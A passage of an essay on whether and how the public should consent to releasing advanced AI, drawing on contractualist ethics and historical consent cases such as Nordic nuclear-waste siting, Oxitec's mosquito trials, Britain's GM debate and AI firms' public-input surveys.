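Wong offers another reason to seek consent that does not depend on any of this. In liberal political theory, a decision is legitimate only if the people it will significantly affect have some say in it. Häggström relies on this reason when he points out that advanced AI would transform work and society even if it killed no one, and that going ahead without democratic consent would seem unjust on those grounds too. This reason supports a right to have a say, which is weaker than a right to refuse.

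### A veto for everyone

The main difficulty, which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson set out in 2006, is that informed consent in the medical sense would let any affected person stop the project by refusing. A procedure that doesn't let people refuse may be useful, but it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" (Hansson, quoted by Häggström) and should not be called informed consent.

If everyone affected had a veto, almost any project that affects many people would be blocked, even if objectors were rare. Suppose only one person in 1,000 would refuse a new power station, and people decide independently. If the station affected 5,000 people, the chance that all of them would agree would be less than 1%. With eight billion people, it would be effectively zero. Some people might also refuse a project they wanted in order to demand payment. Häggström accepts that a universal veto would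 have halted the technological progress that made societies rich.

Hansson also objects that an engineering firm, unlike a hospital treating a patient, often cannot say exactly whom a project will affect. He adds that asking for consent means presenting people with a finished proposal, when they may want to help draw up the alternatives. A public that may only accept or refuse a particular AI system cannot ask for a slower or more limited one.

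Jukka Varelius, whom Häggström cites alongside Hansson, is more optimistic about collective informed consent. Varelius thinks a veto is sometimes appropriate even in collective decisions, and that otherwise each person's influence should depend on how much they have at stake. A family living beside a proposed dam would then have more influence than a distant customer who would save a little on electricity. This approach is less helpful when a danger threatens everyone's life. Each person then has so much at stake that they have a strong case for a veto, and the stakes are so similar that weighting votes by them would produce something close to an ordinary majority vote.

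Collective consent is sometimes at least as good as individual consent. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi and Berjon (2026) propose assemblies that would decide on data use for a whole community, partly because people's data are linked, so one user's decision can affect others. For example, someone who lets an AI assistant read their email also reveals what their friends wrote. Individual consent gives each user too much power here, because it lets them agree on behalf of people who might refuse.

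### Consent through use or payment

Wong describes a model of implied consent in which officials infer from people's choices, such as taking a dangerous job or buying a dangerous product, that they also accept a similar new risk. Starr's comparison of skiing with electricity generation is an early example.

This method requires an objective way to judge whether two risks are similar, which is hard to find when the dangers of one technology are unknown. It also assumes that people apply the same values in markets as in politics and that these values do not change. Wong adds that even if these assumptions were true, the method would let experts infer the public's consent without involving the public.

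Using the product shows at most that someone accepts the risks of being a user. Inaction or everyday conduct can express consent only if the person could have refused by acting differently, and giving up chatbots would not protect anyone from a catastrophe. A worker whose employer requires the software has even less choice.

A developer might instead pay people to accept the risk. This is consent if each person can avoid the risk by refusing the money. If people would be exposed even if they said no sum was enough, the payment is compensation without consent, though it may make imposing the risk fairer.

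Paying everyone to accept the risk would also be enormously expensive. Waisman (2014), in *Reasonable Precaution for the Individual*, uses $5 million as a deliberately low American value for one life. At that rate, compensation for a 1% risk of death would be $50,000 per person, or $400 trillion for eight billion people, which is several times what the world produces in a year. Many poorer people would accept less, but that would make them the cheapest people to endanger. Paying only after a disaster would avoid the initial cost, but nobody would be left to compensate if the disaster were extinction.

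### What people would agree to

Since asking everyone is difficult, a planner might consider what people would agree to if asked. Wong distinguishes an ideal form of this hypothetical consent, which imagines fully rational people choosing in fair conditions, from a non-ideal form, which keeps real features such as unequal power. Both are easier to use than actual consent. But critics such as Ronald Dworkin have questioned the force of hypothetical consent, because nobody has agreed to anything. If fairness or rationality in the imagined conditions justifies the decision, the planner could appeal to those values directly, without relying on consent.

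Contractualists can accept much of this criticism. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon tests whether an act is justifiable to each person, without claiming that anyone has given permission. Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that each person's objection to a principle counts separately, so nobody may add up many people's small complaints to outweigh one person's large complaint. We should therefore save one person from a terminal illness rather than cure any number of other people's mild headaches.

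Risk complicates this test. Rüger discusses an example from the philosopher Johann Frick in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | Effect | Strongest complaint, judged by outcomes | Strongest complaint, judged by prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death | Death | A 0.1% chance of death |
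| 3 | 999,000 children recover, and 1,000 identified children die | Death | Certain death |

With the second vaccine, about 1,000 children will die, and at least one almost certainly will. Ex post contractualism judges by outcomes, so that child's death outweighs a paralysed leg and the first vaccine is the right choice. Under ex ante contractualism, which judges by each person's prospects, a child's complaint about the risk of dying is scaled down in proportion to the chance of death, and the second vaccine is the right choice.

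Frick defends the ex ante view by considering one child alone. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 and death is worth 0. The first vaccine is worth 8 and the second 9.99, so someone who cared only about her would choose the second. The same is true of every other child. Whatever happens, the doctors can tell each family that they did what was best for that child at the time. Scanlon originally judged by outcomes, but in *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013) he accepts that risks should sometimes count ex ante. Rüger notes that Scanlon credits an earlier version of Frick's article.

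### Where the test leads for AI

Ex ante contractualism is much less reassuring when applied to Bostrom's figures. At a 95% risk of extinction, a launch would give each person 70 expected years of life (5% of 1,400). A child who would otherwise live another 75 years could complain of losing five. But an old woman with ten years left could complain of losing 60 if nobody launched, and measured in years, her complaint is far stronger. The theory would therefore approve a launch that would probably kill everyone, even though it is meant to protect individuals from being sacrificed for the total.

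Judging by outcomes does not clearly help. In the vaccine case, we know that some child will die, but a launch with a 5% chance of killing everyone has a 95% chance of killing no one. An ex post contractualist could give full weight to the complaints people would have if the disaster happened, but almost any policy might kill somebody, so this would forbid far too much. Discounting those complaints by the probability of disaster would bring back the ex ante view. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the general dilemma, in which complaints based on outcomes make most public policy hard to justify, while complaints based only on prospects may leave little to distinguish contractualism from adding up harms and benefits.

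Waisman shows that cost-benefit analysis and comparisons between individuals can still lead to different decisions when different people bear the risks and the costs. A city of five million is building a bridge, and safety nets would reduce the expected deaths among 2,000 workers from two to one. The nets cost $10 million and save one life, worth $5 million on his figures, so they fail a cost-benefit test. But they cost each resident only $2, while the reduction in risk is worth $2,500 to each worker. Waisman compares one resident with one worker and concludes that the city should buy the nets.

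His principle would favour many AI safety measures whose cost developers could spread over millions of customers. But he requires precautions only up to the point where they would threaten the activity's long-term survival, so the principle cannot require developers not to build superintelligence, even if that is the only adequate precaution. This limit makes sense for bridges, but it assumes that the activity is worth keeping, which opponents of superintelligence dispute.

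Rüger has a different objection, that ex ante contractualism makes too much depend on ignorance. In Rüger's example, a villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of thick glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, injuring everyone in them and reducing their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualism requires you to save her. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage's expected well-being is about 9.6 if the villain kills one person and 9.5 if he injures 25, so ex ante contractualism requires you to let him kill.

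Rüger sees no reason why painting the boxes should matter. The same worry applies to AI releases that would kill some people and benefit the rest, since a developer would face weaker complaints if it did not know who the victims would be. Frick allows decision-makers to proceed without identifying the victims only if there are justifiable limits on what they can spend to find out, so they may not choose ignorance for convenience.

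*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes reducing complaints according to the objective risk people face rather than what the decision-maker knows. Zeta's complaint would presumably then keep its full strength in an opaque box. The proposal could be very demanding for AI, because whether a trained system will turn on people may already depend on facts that its testers have failed to discover. The objective chance of disaster could then be close to 100% even when the testers' best estimate is 5%. But it is hard to see how a developer could follow a rule based on a probability that nobody can know.

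Ex ante contractualism also struggles to justify compensation after an accident, because if a risk was justifiable to everyone beforehand, it is not obvious why the people it harms should receive anything extra. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the theory cannot explain why victims of useful but risky practices deserve reasonable compensation. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen tries to combine the two views by counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. On that approach, living under a serious risk is a burden even for people who escape harm.

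### Reasonable people who would refuse

These arguments mostly rely on expected value to measure a person's prospects, a method that risk-avoidant people dispute. Scharding's *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020) criticizes contractualists for overlooking such disagreement.

This problem doesn't show up in the vaccine example because the risk is so small. To someone with *r*(*p*) = *p*², the second vaccine is worth 9.98, well above 8. If it gave each child only an 85% chance of recovery, its expected value would be 8.5, so on the ex ante view it would still be better than a paralysed leg. The cautious person would value it at 7.2 and refuse. If the doctors later told this person that they had done what was best for them, that would be untrue by the person's own standard.

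Attitudes to risk can also reverse the hostages' preference. If they are cautious, with *r*(*p*) = *p*², letting the villain kill is worth about 9.2 to each of them, and having him fire at the 25 thick boxes is worth 9.5. They would therefore prefer the option Rüger thinks is right, but for their own safety rather than for Zeta's sake.

The AI launch with a 95% risk of extinction, worth 70 expected years to a risk-neutral person, is worth only 3.5 years to someone with this attitude. Ex ante contractualism could avoid its most alarming result by using each person's own attitude to risk in place of expected value. But if the old woman is bold and the child is cautious, each can reasonably reject what the other wants. Scharding's remedy, a limit based on average attitudes, still exposes the more cautious half to more risk than they would accept. Hypothetical consent works less well for a disputed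 release, because reasonable people would disagree about it.

### Consent by vote or representation

A vote avoids guessing what people would say, but it may not be a form of consent. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Medical vs. Democratic Consent* (2011) points out that when "the people" choose a policy, some of them chose it and others chose a competing one. Elections also bundle many issues together, so voters rarely get to decide on a particular policy separately. *Democracy as Uninformed Non-Consent* rejects the philosopher Carol Gould's suggestion that democratic institutions can serve as mechanisms of informed consent, and adds that voters' ignorance and irrationality hinder good regulation.

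These critics are right that someone who votes no has not consented, but collective consent does not require everyone's agreement. Its authority over the minority has to come from something like giving everyone an equal say. That is a respectable basis for political decisions, but it differs from individual agreement, so medical ethics supports collective consent much less than the shared word "consent" suggests.

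Wong notes that people who favour participatory democracy tend to want explicit consent from those affected, while people who favour representative democracy may accept decisions by legitimate institutions. He cites an argument by Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer that climate engineering experiments would be legitimate if institutions representing everyone affected approved them and respected people's moral rights. By that standard, the US government's approval would not be enough for a dangerous AI, since about 96% of the people at risk live outside the US.

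Some philosophers also think that people can lose the authority to refuse. In *Earned Consent*, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue that solar geoengineering may go ahead without the consent of those who contributed most to the emissions it is meant to counteract. The argument is plausible for a rich country that keeps polluting while it blocks a remedy. It does little to justify releasing AI without consent, because most people who might refuse did nothing to create the danger. It would apply more strongly to a country that hosts the leading AI companies and refuses to accept safety limits.

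### Demands for consent to advanced AI

The best-known demand for public consent is the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, organized by the Future of Life Institute, which calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is both scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the statement launched on 22 October and that its signatories included the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates.

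Signing the Statement is closer to withholding consent than answering a poll is, because people sign in order to object. But the signatories are self-selected and are a tiny fraction of those at risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, cites the institute's poll as showing 64% agreement with the Statement. This slightly overstates the result, because the answers behind that figure were not about the public's right to decide.

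The Statement does not define "buy-in", which could mean a vote, a run of favourable polls or just a lack of protest. Buy-in is also easier to manufacture than informed consent, since a company could win it through advertising without anyone understanding the danger. The scientific condition limits this problem, because popularity alone would not lift the ban. A later declaration, *Say No To Reckless AI* by Stop the Race to Replace Humans, repeats both conditions but weakens the scientific one slightly, from a consensus that development "will be" safe to a consensus that it "can be".

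Häggström proposes a more specific procedure, an election fought on AI risk. This would address the complaint about bundled issues better than an ordinary election, but it would still be national. He also wants regulation to begin in the United States, where the leading companies are, with binding international agreements soon afterwards. Such agreements could give other countries a say, at least through their governments.

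In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Truthdig, 2026), Émile Torres accuses the companies of tyranny. Torres recalls that in 2016 Sam Altman described a plan for people across the world to elect representatives to a new OpenAI governance board. No such board exists, and Torres calls the promise a lie, though Altman may have meant it and later abandoned the plan. Torres's stronger complaint is that company leaders promise a flourishing democracy after superintelligence arrives but give the public no say in whether to build it. Torres wants people from every nation and culture to take part in the design from the start, which would also answer Hansson's objection to consulting people about finished proposals.

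Torres also predicts that a public vote would probably end the whole enterprise, because people increasingly dislike it. In a Glassdoor survey, for example, the share of American employees with a favourable opinion of AI fell from 81% in 2019 to 43%. But people can dislike a technology without voting to abolish it, and voters in the AI Policy Institute survey preferred safety standards to even a temporary ban by about three to one.

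A defender of the companies can reply that nobody held a vote on electricity, cars or the internet either. This is a good argument against requiring consent for every new technology, but it is weaker here, because the makers of those technologies did not warn that their inventions might kill everyone. Torres imagines a fertilizer company announcing that its new compound might detonate and wipe out North America. Most people would expect the authorities to stop the company at once, without a referendum. The example is persuasive, but it suggests that some risks are too high to impose even if a majority agrees.

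The best reply is that a ban can also leave people worse off without their consent. It might delay a cure for a patient with an incurable disease, yet the Statement requires public support only for lifting its ban, not for introducing it. The need for consent is not the same in both cases, because the patient has a claim not to be endangered by a developer but no similar claim to have the developer build a cure. Still, a ban would legally prevent people from working on something they think could save lives, so a government would need a democratic mandate for it too.

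## Panels, votes and local vetoes in past technology decisions

A government seeking a democratic mandate for a dangerous technology could learn from earlier attempts. The clearest cases of consent involve nuclear waste, because Swedish and Finnish law lets a municipality refuse to host it. Elsewhere, officials have mostly asked for the public's opinion but made the decision themselves.

### Sweden's search for a willing host

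In the early 1980s SKB, the company that manages Sweden's nuclear waste, drilled test holes around the country without first asking permission. It wanted to find the best bedrock for burying spent fuel. According to *Stakeholder involvement in Swedish nuclear waste management* (2007), SKB presented the drilling as basic research and told residents little about it. Opponents formed protest groups at 17 of the planned sites. At Kynnefjäll, on the west coast, they guarded the roads day and night for almost 20 years, and nobody ever drilled there.

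In 1992, SKB, Sweden's nuclear waste company, wrote to all 286 Swedish municipalities, asking whether any would let it study their suitability for a waste repository, with no further commitment. A handful responded, and two in the sparsely populated north, Storuman and Malå, agreed to a study. Both then held referendums on whether to continue. In Storuman, 71% voted against in 1995, and in Malå 54% did so two years later, so SKB looked elsewhere.

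SKB complained that Storuman's voters had relied on emotion, since 55% had made up their minds when they first heard of the plan. But many residents asked why the north should store the waste when all the reactors were in the south, a question that studying the rock could not settle. The voters' information was also not neutral, because SKB paid for and ran both studies, and local politicians sat beside its managers on the steering committees. The government later offered municipalities money for independent reviews, so Malå's voters had an independent review before their referendum.

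SKB then turned to municipalities that already had nuclear facilities. Östhammar agreed to a study within four weeks. Oskarshamn took 17 months. It had already obtained up to two million kronor a year from the national Nuclear Waste Fund to build its own expertise. Varberg, which had a minor earthquake around the time of the invitation, refused.

Östhammar's council finally voted 38 to 7 in October 2020 to accept the repository. MKG's *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel* (2020) notes that 70% to 80% of residents had supported it in polls for years, and that the area relies heavily on nuclear jobs. The national government approved the repository in January 2022. In April 2026, Oskarshamn Municipality's *Protokoll LSN 2026-04-30* (2026) recorded that groundwork had begun and that SKB planned to start blasting underground in 2027.

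MKG, which reviews nuclear waste plans for Swedish environmental groups, thought the council had voted too soon. SKB had just reported on copper samples that had spent 20 years in repository conditions. MKG read the results as showing extensive corrosion, which matters because the waste will lie in copper canisters. The radiation safety authority was still reviewing the results when the council voted. The council was free to refuse, but its consent was rather poorly informed, like that of a patient who agrees to an operation the day before an important test result.

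Swedish law also lets the national government override a municipality's veto of nuclear waste, but not if a more willing municipality or a better site might exist. After the protests, SKB had argued that much of Sweden's bedrock was good enough, which made it almost impossible to show that no alternative existed. In 1997 the environment minister also assured the municipalities that the government considered an override unacceptable.

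SKB had set out to find the safest rock but ended up looking for adequate rock in places where residents would accept the waste. Government reviewers objected that SKB had too little evidence for its argument that so much of the country was suitable. If they were right, the search for consent may have led to a somewhat less safe site, and people living there thousands of years from now would bear the extra risk.

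### Eurajoki's agreement

Finland's veto has no such exception. According to PNNL, an American national laboratory, all four final candidate sites there were suitable in geology and long-term safety. The choice therefore depended on local acceptance and economics. Finland chose Olkiluoto, in the municipality of Eurajoki, which already had a nuclear power station.

In the 1980s, the power company TVO supplied about a third of the tax revenue of Eurajoki, a Finnish municipality. Kojo (2008), in *Compensation as Means for Local Acceptance*, used the minutes of private meetings to trace how Eurajoki came to agree to host nuclear waste. Its council voted in 1993 to keep a policy against hosting the waste, but dropped the policy a year later, after Finland had banned nuclear waste exports. Councillors had also heard that the repository might go to the neighbouring municipality, only a few hundred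 metres from the Olkiluoto site, which would have left Eurajoki with much the same risk and none of the tax revenue.

From 1998, local politicians negotiated compensation with TVO and Posiva, the company responsible for the waste. Posiva lent the municipality €6.9 million for a new home for the elderly. It also rented a mansion from the municipality, and the rent repaid the loan. In January 2000, the council approved the repository by 20 votes to 7. Researchers could not see the minutes until a court ruled in their favour in 2006.

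The payment alone does not invalidate the agreement, since Eurajoki could have refused both the money and the waste. Eurajoki's dependence on one company and its lack of independent advice are more worrying. Finnish municipalities, unlike Swedish ones, had no public money to commission their own studies.

In October 2026 the Finnish government granted Posiva the world's first operating licence for a spent-fuel repository (World Nuclear News, *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository*, 2026). Posiva cannot start until the regulator completes a final inspection, and it expects to keep burying waste until the 2120s, when everyone who voted in 2000 will be dead.

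Sweden and Finland found hosts for their nuclear waste repositories partly because each needed only one. If each of Sweden's 286 municipalities had only a 1% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would agree would be 1 − 0.99²⁸⁶, or about 94%. By contrast, a single refusal stops a project that needs everyone's permission. A local veto is therefore much less of an obstacle to a developer than a universal one, but it works only if the host can take on most of the risk.

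### Local, state and federal consent in the United States

In 1987, the US Congress named Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate site for a nuclear waste repository, and in 2002 it overrode the state's formal objection. The Obama administration later abandoned the project. Utility Dive reports that Yucca Mountain is still the legally designated repository, although the current energy secretary, Chris Wright, has made clear that it is not the solution.

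*GAO urges Congress to address spent fuel stalemate* (Radwaste Solutions, 2021) reported that the Department of Energy began designing a consent-based process in 2015 and had not finished it six years later. *Interim storage consortia progress report due in December, DOE official says* (Leone, 2024) reported that outside groups were still helping the department define consent and decide who could give it in September 2024. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had recommended a law authorizing such a process, but in February 2025 it recorded that Congress had not acted.

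A dispute in New Mexico shows why it is hard to decide who can consent. Holtec planned a temporary nuclear waste store there with a willing local partner, the Eddy-Lea Energy Alliance. Nuclear Engineering International's *Holtec scraps NM waste storage plan* reports that federal regulators licensed the store in 2023, the same year that New Mexico banned such storage without the state's explicit consent. An appeals court cancelled the licence, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that opponents of a similar store in Texas had no standing to challenge its licence, a ruling that would have restored Holtec's too.

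Holtec gave up its New Mexico project even though it had a local partner and a favourable court ruling. The state's governor had promised to do everything possible to stop the project, according to The Texas Tribune's *Supreme Court clears the way for temporary nuclear waste storage in Texas* (2025). The state's opposition was enough to make the project impractical, and the company said it would look for more amenable states.

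The department tried again in January 2026, inviting states to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses" that would combine waste management with more attractive industries, such as making nuclear fuel. Twenty-six states submitted 28 applications, a far better response than SKB's letter got. In July, five of the states signed memorandums, which POWER's *Five States Emerge as Finalists for DOE’s Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses* describes as non-binding. The applications are weak evidence that anyone has consented to a repository, because a state may want the factories and only tolerate the waste. State officials also applied on behalf of towns that may still object.

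### Two votes in the Florida Keys

In 2016, the British company Oxitec wanted to release genetically modified male mosquitoes in Key Haven, a small community in the Florida Keys. The males would mate with wild females of the species that spreads Zika and dengue, and their offspring would die. Federal regulators approved the trial in August. Many residents objected, so the local mosquito control board put two non-binding questions on the November ballot, one for Key Haven and one for all of Monroe County.

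Key Haven rejected Oxitec's trial by 65% to 35%, while the county supported it by 58% to 42% (WLRN, 2016). Cayman Compass noted that most board members had said they would respect the voters' wishes, which was difficult because the two results conflicted. The board voted three to two to approve a contract with Oxitec, but the company had to find another site and apply for federal approval again. In 2021 it released a different strain in other parts of the Keys without another referendum.

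Moving the trial respected both results in a way, since voters had approved it across the county as a whole but rejected it in Key Haven. The board's chairman said only two precincts in the county had voted against the mosquitoes, so most of the alternative neighbourhoods had apparently supported a trial. But Oxitec had proposed Key Haven as the site, so some people elsewhere may have voted for a trial they expected to happen in someone else's neighbourhood.

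The ballot also gave voters little balanced information. ContagionLive's *Election Results Show Split on Using GMO-mosquitoes in Florida* (2016) quotes the Key Haven question, which said the trial's purpose was to "suppress an invasive mosquito that carries mosquito-borne diseases" and did not mention any possible harm. A campaign in favour of the trial put up signs and sent mail to residents. Key Haven's voters rejected the trial despite the wording and the campaign, which makes their opposition more convincing than the county's support.

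### Britain's debate on genetically modified crops

In the summer of 2003, the British government sponsored a national debate called "GM Nation?" before deciding whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. The government promised to take the public's views into account alongside expert advice (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006, *On evaluating the GM Nation?*), but it did not promise to follow them. Anyone could attend a meeting or complete a questionnaire, and the organisers received more than 36,000 questionnaires.

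People who give up an evening for an open meeting on GM crops probably care about them more than most. The organisers therefore recruited a few small groups from the general public, who met twice over two weeks. They called these a control group and used them to argue that the open meetings had not just attracted an unrepresentative minority of activists. According to the Open University, critics challenged this comparison, and the organisers then played it down, saying the groups were mainly useful for showing how people's views developed.

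Better evidence came from a survey of 1,363 people just after the debate. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. In *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making*, Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005) compared the survey with the open questionnaires and found that the questionnaires did not fully represent public opinion and that much of the public was ambivalent.

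The debate did reflect the direction of public opinion, since opponents also outnumbered supporters in the survey, by almost three to one. But it made opposition look more widespread and settled than it was. In the survey, 85% thought too little was known about the long-term effects of GM food on health, while 44% saw possible benefits for the environment and 56% for developing countries. Someone with these views might change their mind after better safety research, whereas a committed opponent probably would not.

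The debate also took place before the government had finished gathering evidence. *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003), a parliamentary committee's report, said that the official reviews of the science and economics and the results of large field trials came out too late to inform the discussion. It called the debate "an opportunity missed" and blamed the government for giving it too little money and time.

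In March 2004, the government approved one GM maize in principle and refused GM beet and oilseed rape. The maize's developer withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. The field trials had found that growing the GM beet and rape was worse for wildlife than growing conventional varieties, while growing the GM maize was better. The public had not distinguished between the crops in this way. The debate may have made ministers more cautious, but the decision followed the trial results so closely that it could have been the same without any debate.

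### The Saami Council and a balloon flight

Harvard researchers planned a balloon flight for 2021 from Kiruna, in the Sámi homeland in northern Sweden. The flight was part of SCoPEx, a research project on cooling the planet with airborne particles. Nobody had asked the Saami Council, which represents Sámi people in the Nordic countries and Russia, about the flight. It would only have tested equipment, and the researchers intended to consult the public later, before or during the tests that released particles.

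In February 2021, the Saami Council and several Swedish environmental groups wrote to the project's advisory committee demanding that it cancel the flight. The council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* says they feared catastrophic consequences from the technology itself. A month later, Harvard and the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. The researchers also decided to consult the public before any future test, according to *An Indigenous Group’s Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice*. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without ever flying the balloon.

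The council's letter had more effect than the 36,000 British questionnaires, although the council had no legal veto and the letter was not a vote of the Sámi people. One reason is that Harvard needed the Swedish Space Corporation's launch site, and a dispute with an Indigenous people would have embarrassed both organizations. The flight was also easy to cancel, since no company's income depended on it.

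The Saami Council objected to the whole SCoPEx programme, not just the equipment test flight. In its *Petition*, the council argued that there were no acceptable reasons to conduct SCoPEx "in Sweden or elsewhere". Häggström similarly wants a limit on AI risk to cover a series of releases rather than one model. Considering only who was affected by the flight would have favoured the researchers, because the test posed little danger to anyone in Kiruna and so left residents little to consent to.

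If the research programme is what matters, the people affected include everyone whose climate it might eventually change. Some of them live in much hotter countries and might want the research to continue. Like the Sámi, who had no say in planning the research, they had no say in cancelling it.

### A village's agreement in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria, a research project with funding from the Gates Foundation, did ask local people. It aims to suppress malaria mosquitoes with a gene drive, a genetic change that nearly all of a carrier's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half. If 1% of mosquitoes carried such a change, the population mixed freely and carriers bred as well as the others, the share of carriers would almost double in each of the first few generations and be above 70% after seven.

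The project is working towards this goal in steps, starting with modified mosquitoes that have no gene drive and so should not spread in this way. On 11 August 2025, researchers released about 16,000 males in the village of Souroukoudingan. Their offspring are almost all male, and only female mosquitoes bite. Target Malaria (2025) says it had approval from the national biosafety and environmental agencies and an ethics committee, and the agreement of the communities where it worked.

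The project ended within two weeks. Officials sealed its facilities on 18 August, and on 22 August the research ministry announced that all the project's activities would end and its remaining mosquitoes would be destroyed. Patinvoh (2025) notes in *Burkina* that the ministry did not clearly explain why. Campaigners' complaints about the release had included ecological risks and a lack of transparency, according to The North Africa Post's *Burkina Faso grounds Gates-backed mosquito project amid sovereignty, ethics row* (2025).

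Burkina Faso's ruler, Captain Ibrahim Traoré, took power in a coup in 2022, and nobody held a national vote on the mosquitoes, so this was not a case of national democracy correcting a local decision. But it shows that a community's agreement gives a project little protection. If the village had refused, the researchers would presumably have gone elsewhere, but its agreement could not make the government let them stay.

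It was reasonable to ask only the village about mosquitoes that would soon die out, but not about a gene drive, because those mosquitoes could spread to other villages and across borders. Even a fair national referendum on a gene drive would leave out people in Mali or Ghana who might be exposed to any ecological harm and might also stop catching malaria.

### How a mini-public works

Open debates attract people who already hold firm views, and referendum voters may not have studied the question. A mini-public is meant to avoid both problems. Organisers usually invite thousands of randomly chosen households. From the people who accept, they draw a group by lot that matches the population in age, sex, education and region. They commonly pay members so that people on low incomes can afford to take part.

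The group meets over several days or weekends. Members hear from experts and campaigners on different sides, question them, and discuss the evidence in small groups with a trained facilitator. They then draft recommendations and vote on them. In a variant called a deliberative poll, participants answer the same questions before and after the discussions, and researchers measure how their opinions changed.

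The lottery makes the group more typical of the public than the audience of an open meeting, but most people decline the invitation, and those who accept may be unusually trusting or interested in politics. Results also vary by chance. If 60% of the population would support a release after hearing the evidence, a random panel of 100 will usually contain between 50 and 70 supporters, so a narrow majority on the panel is weak evidence of what the population would conclude.

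A mini-public can also miss a small group with a lot at stake. If one person in 1,000 lives near a proposed site, a random panel of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including anyone who does. Organisers can reserve places for such people, but they must first decide who is especially affected.

### Asking the public about AI

AI companies have borrowed parts of this method. In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of deciding how AI systems should behave. That year, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. Roughly half of the public's principles overlapped with those the company already used.

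Meta came closer to a mini-public in 2023, when it worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab to hold a deliberative poll on how chatbots should behave. About 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed the subject in small groups and could question experts, so their answers were probably better informed than those in an ordinary survey. But Meta chose the subject, and the participants were not deciding whether it should release a model.

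OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a survey of over 1,000 people around the world about how OpenAI's models should behave. The company compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that sets out its rules for the models' behaviour. It found that people largely agreed with the existing rules, and changed some of them where people did not.

This gave the public some influence over a product but not over its release, and OpenAI decided which changes to adopt. The company published the results about three weeks after it had launched GPT-5, and ranking chatbot answers gave people no way to say that OpenAI should not build more powerful systems at all. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that such exercises "help keep humanity in control" of how people use AI and how it behaves. That description is generous, because the company is free to reject the public's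 advice.

Independent groups have asked broader questions. In November 2023, the British campaign group Connected by Data convened 11 people, chosen by lot, to follow the public events around the first international AI safety summit and make recommendations. In 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union, Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI with 60 members, also chosen by lot. The Collective Intelligence Project has since run repeated surveys across dozens of countries. These groups could discuss whether AI was developing in the right direction, but no company or government had agreed to be bound by their answers.

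None of these exercises could have stopped a release. The company exercises were about a model's behaviour, and the independent panels could only advise. In principle, a government could give a mini-public more power, for example by showing it the evidence from a developer's safety tests and promising not to license the model unless two-thirds of the members agreed. The panel would have to meet before the developer finished the model, or commercial pressure would leave it in much the same position as the participants in "GM Nation?", who debated before the evidence was available.

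### Who could refuse, and who was affected

The formal status of the public's answer did not reliably predict what happened next.

| Case | Legal force of the answer | Answer | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storuman and Malå | Right to withdraw | No | SKB looked elsewhere |
| Östhammar and Eurajoki | Veto | Yes | Governments approved repositories |
| Key Haven and Monroe County | Advisory | No and yes | Oxitec moved the trial |
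| "GM Nation?" | Advisory | Mostly opposed | Government approved one crop and refused two |
| Saami Council | None | No | Harvard cancelled the flight |
| Souroukoudingan | Local agreement | Yes | Government ended the project |
| OpenAI's 2025 survey | Advisory | Mostly agreed with existing rules | OpenAI changed some rules |

Key Haven and the Saami Council got what they wanted without having a veto. In both cases, as in Storuman and Malå, the people who refused lived where the developer wanted to work. At least at first, the developer could respect their refusal by going somewhere else, without giving up the technology. "GM Nation?" was about the technology itself, and the government kept much more freedom to disagree with the public in that case.

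The result often depended on who was asked, but asking a smaller area did not always make refusal more likely. Key Haven was more hostile to the trial than the county around it, while Holtec's local partner was more welcoming to a nuclear store than the state of New Mexico was. The distribution of benefits probably explains the difference. Everyone in the Keys could gain from a successful trial, but only Key Haven would host it. A nuclear store brings jobs and tax revenue to the nearest towns, while the rest of the state gets little except the risk of an accident.

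The people who lose most from a project can live just outside the area that decides on it. To reach Malå, nuclear waste would have had to pass through Skellefteå and Norsjö, which had both said they would not allow it. In the 1980s, Swedish conservationists complained that a different waste store, at Forsmark, lay upstream of Finland's Åland islands, whose residents had no vote in the municipality of Östhammar. A developer who can choose which area decides can often find one where most people expect to gain.

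For advanced AI, the equivalent of Eurajoki might be the AI companies' own workers, or the towns and states that collect taxes from the companies. Many of the AI workers in the Bryson Gillette poll supported unrestricted development, but their agreement would tell us little about whether other people agree, and a catastrophe would harm those people too. SKB and Oxitec responded to refusals by moving their projects, but moving an AI project would not protect the people who refused, because a dangerous system released from another country would expose the same eight billion people.

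## How much authority public attitudes should have over a release

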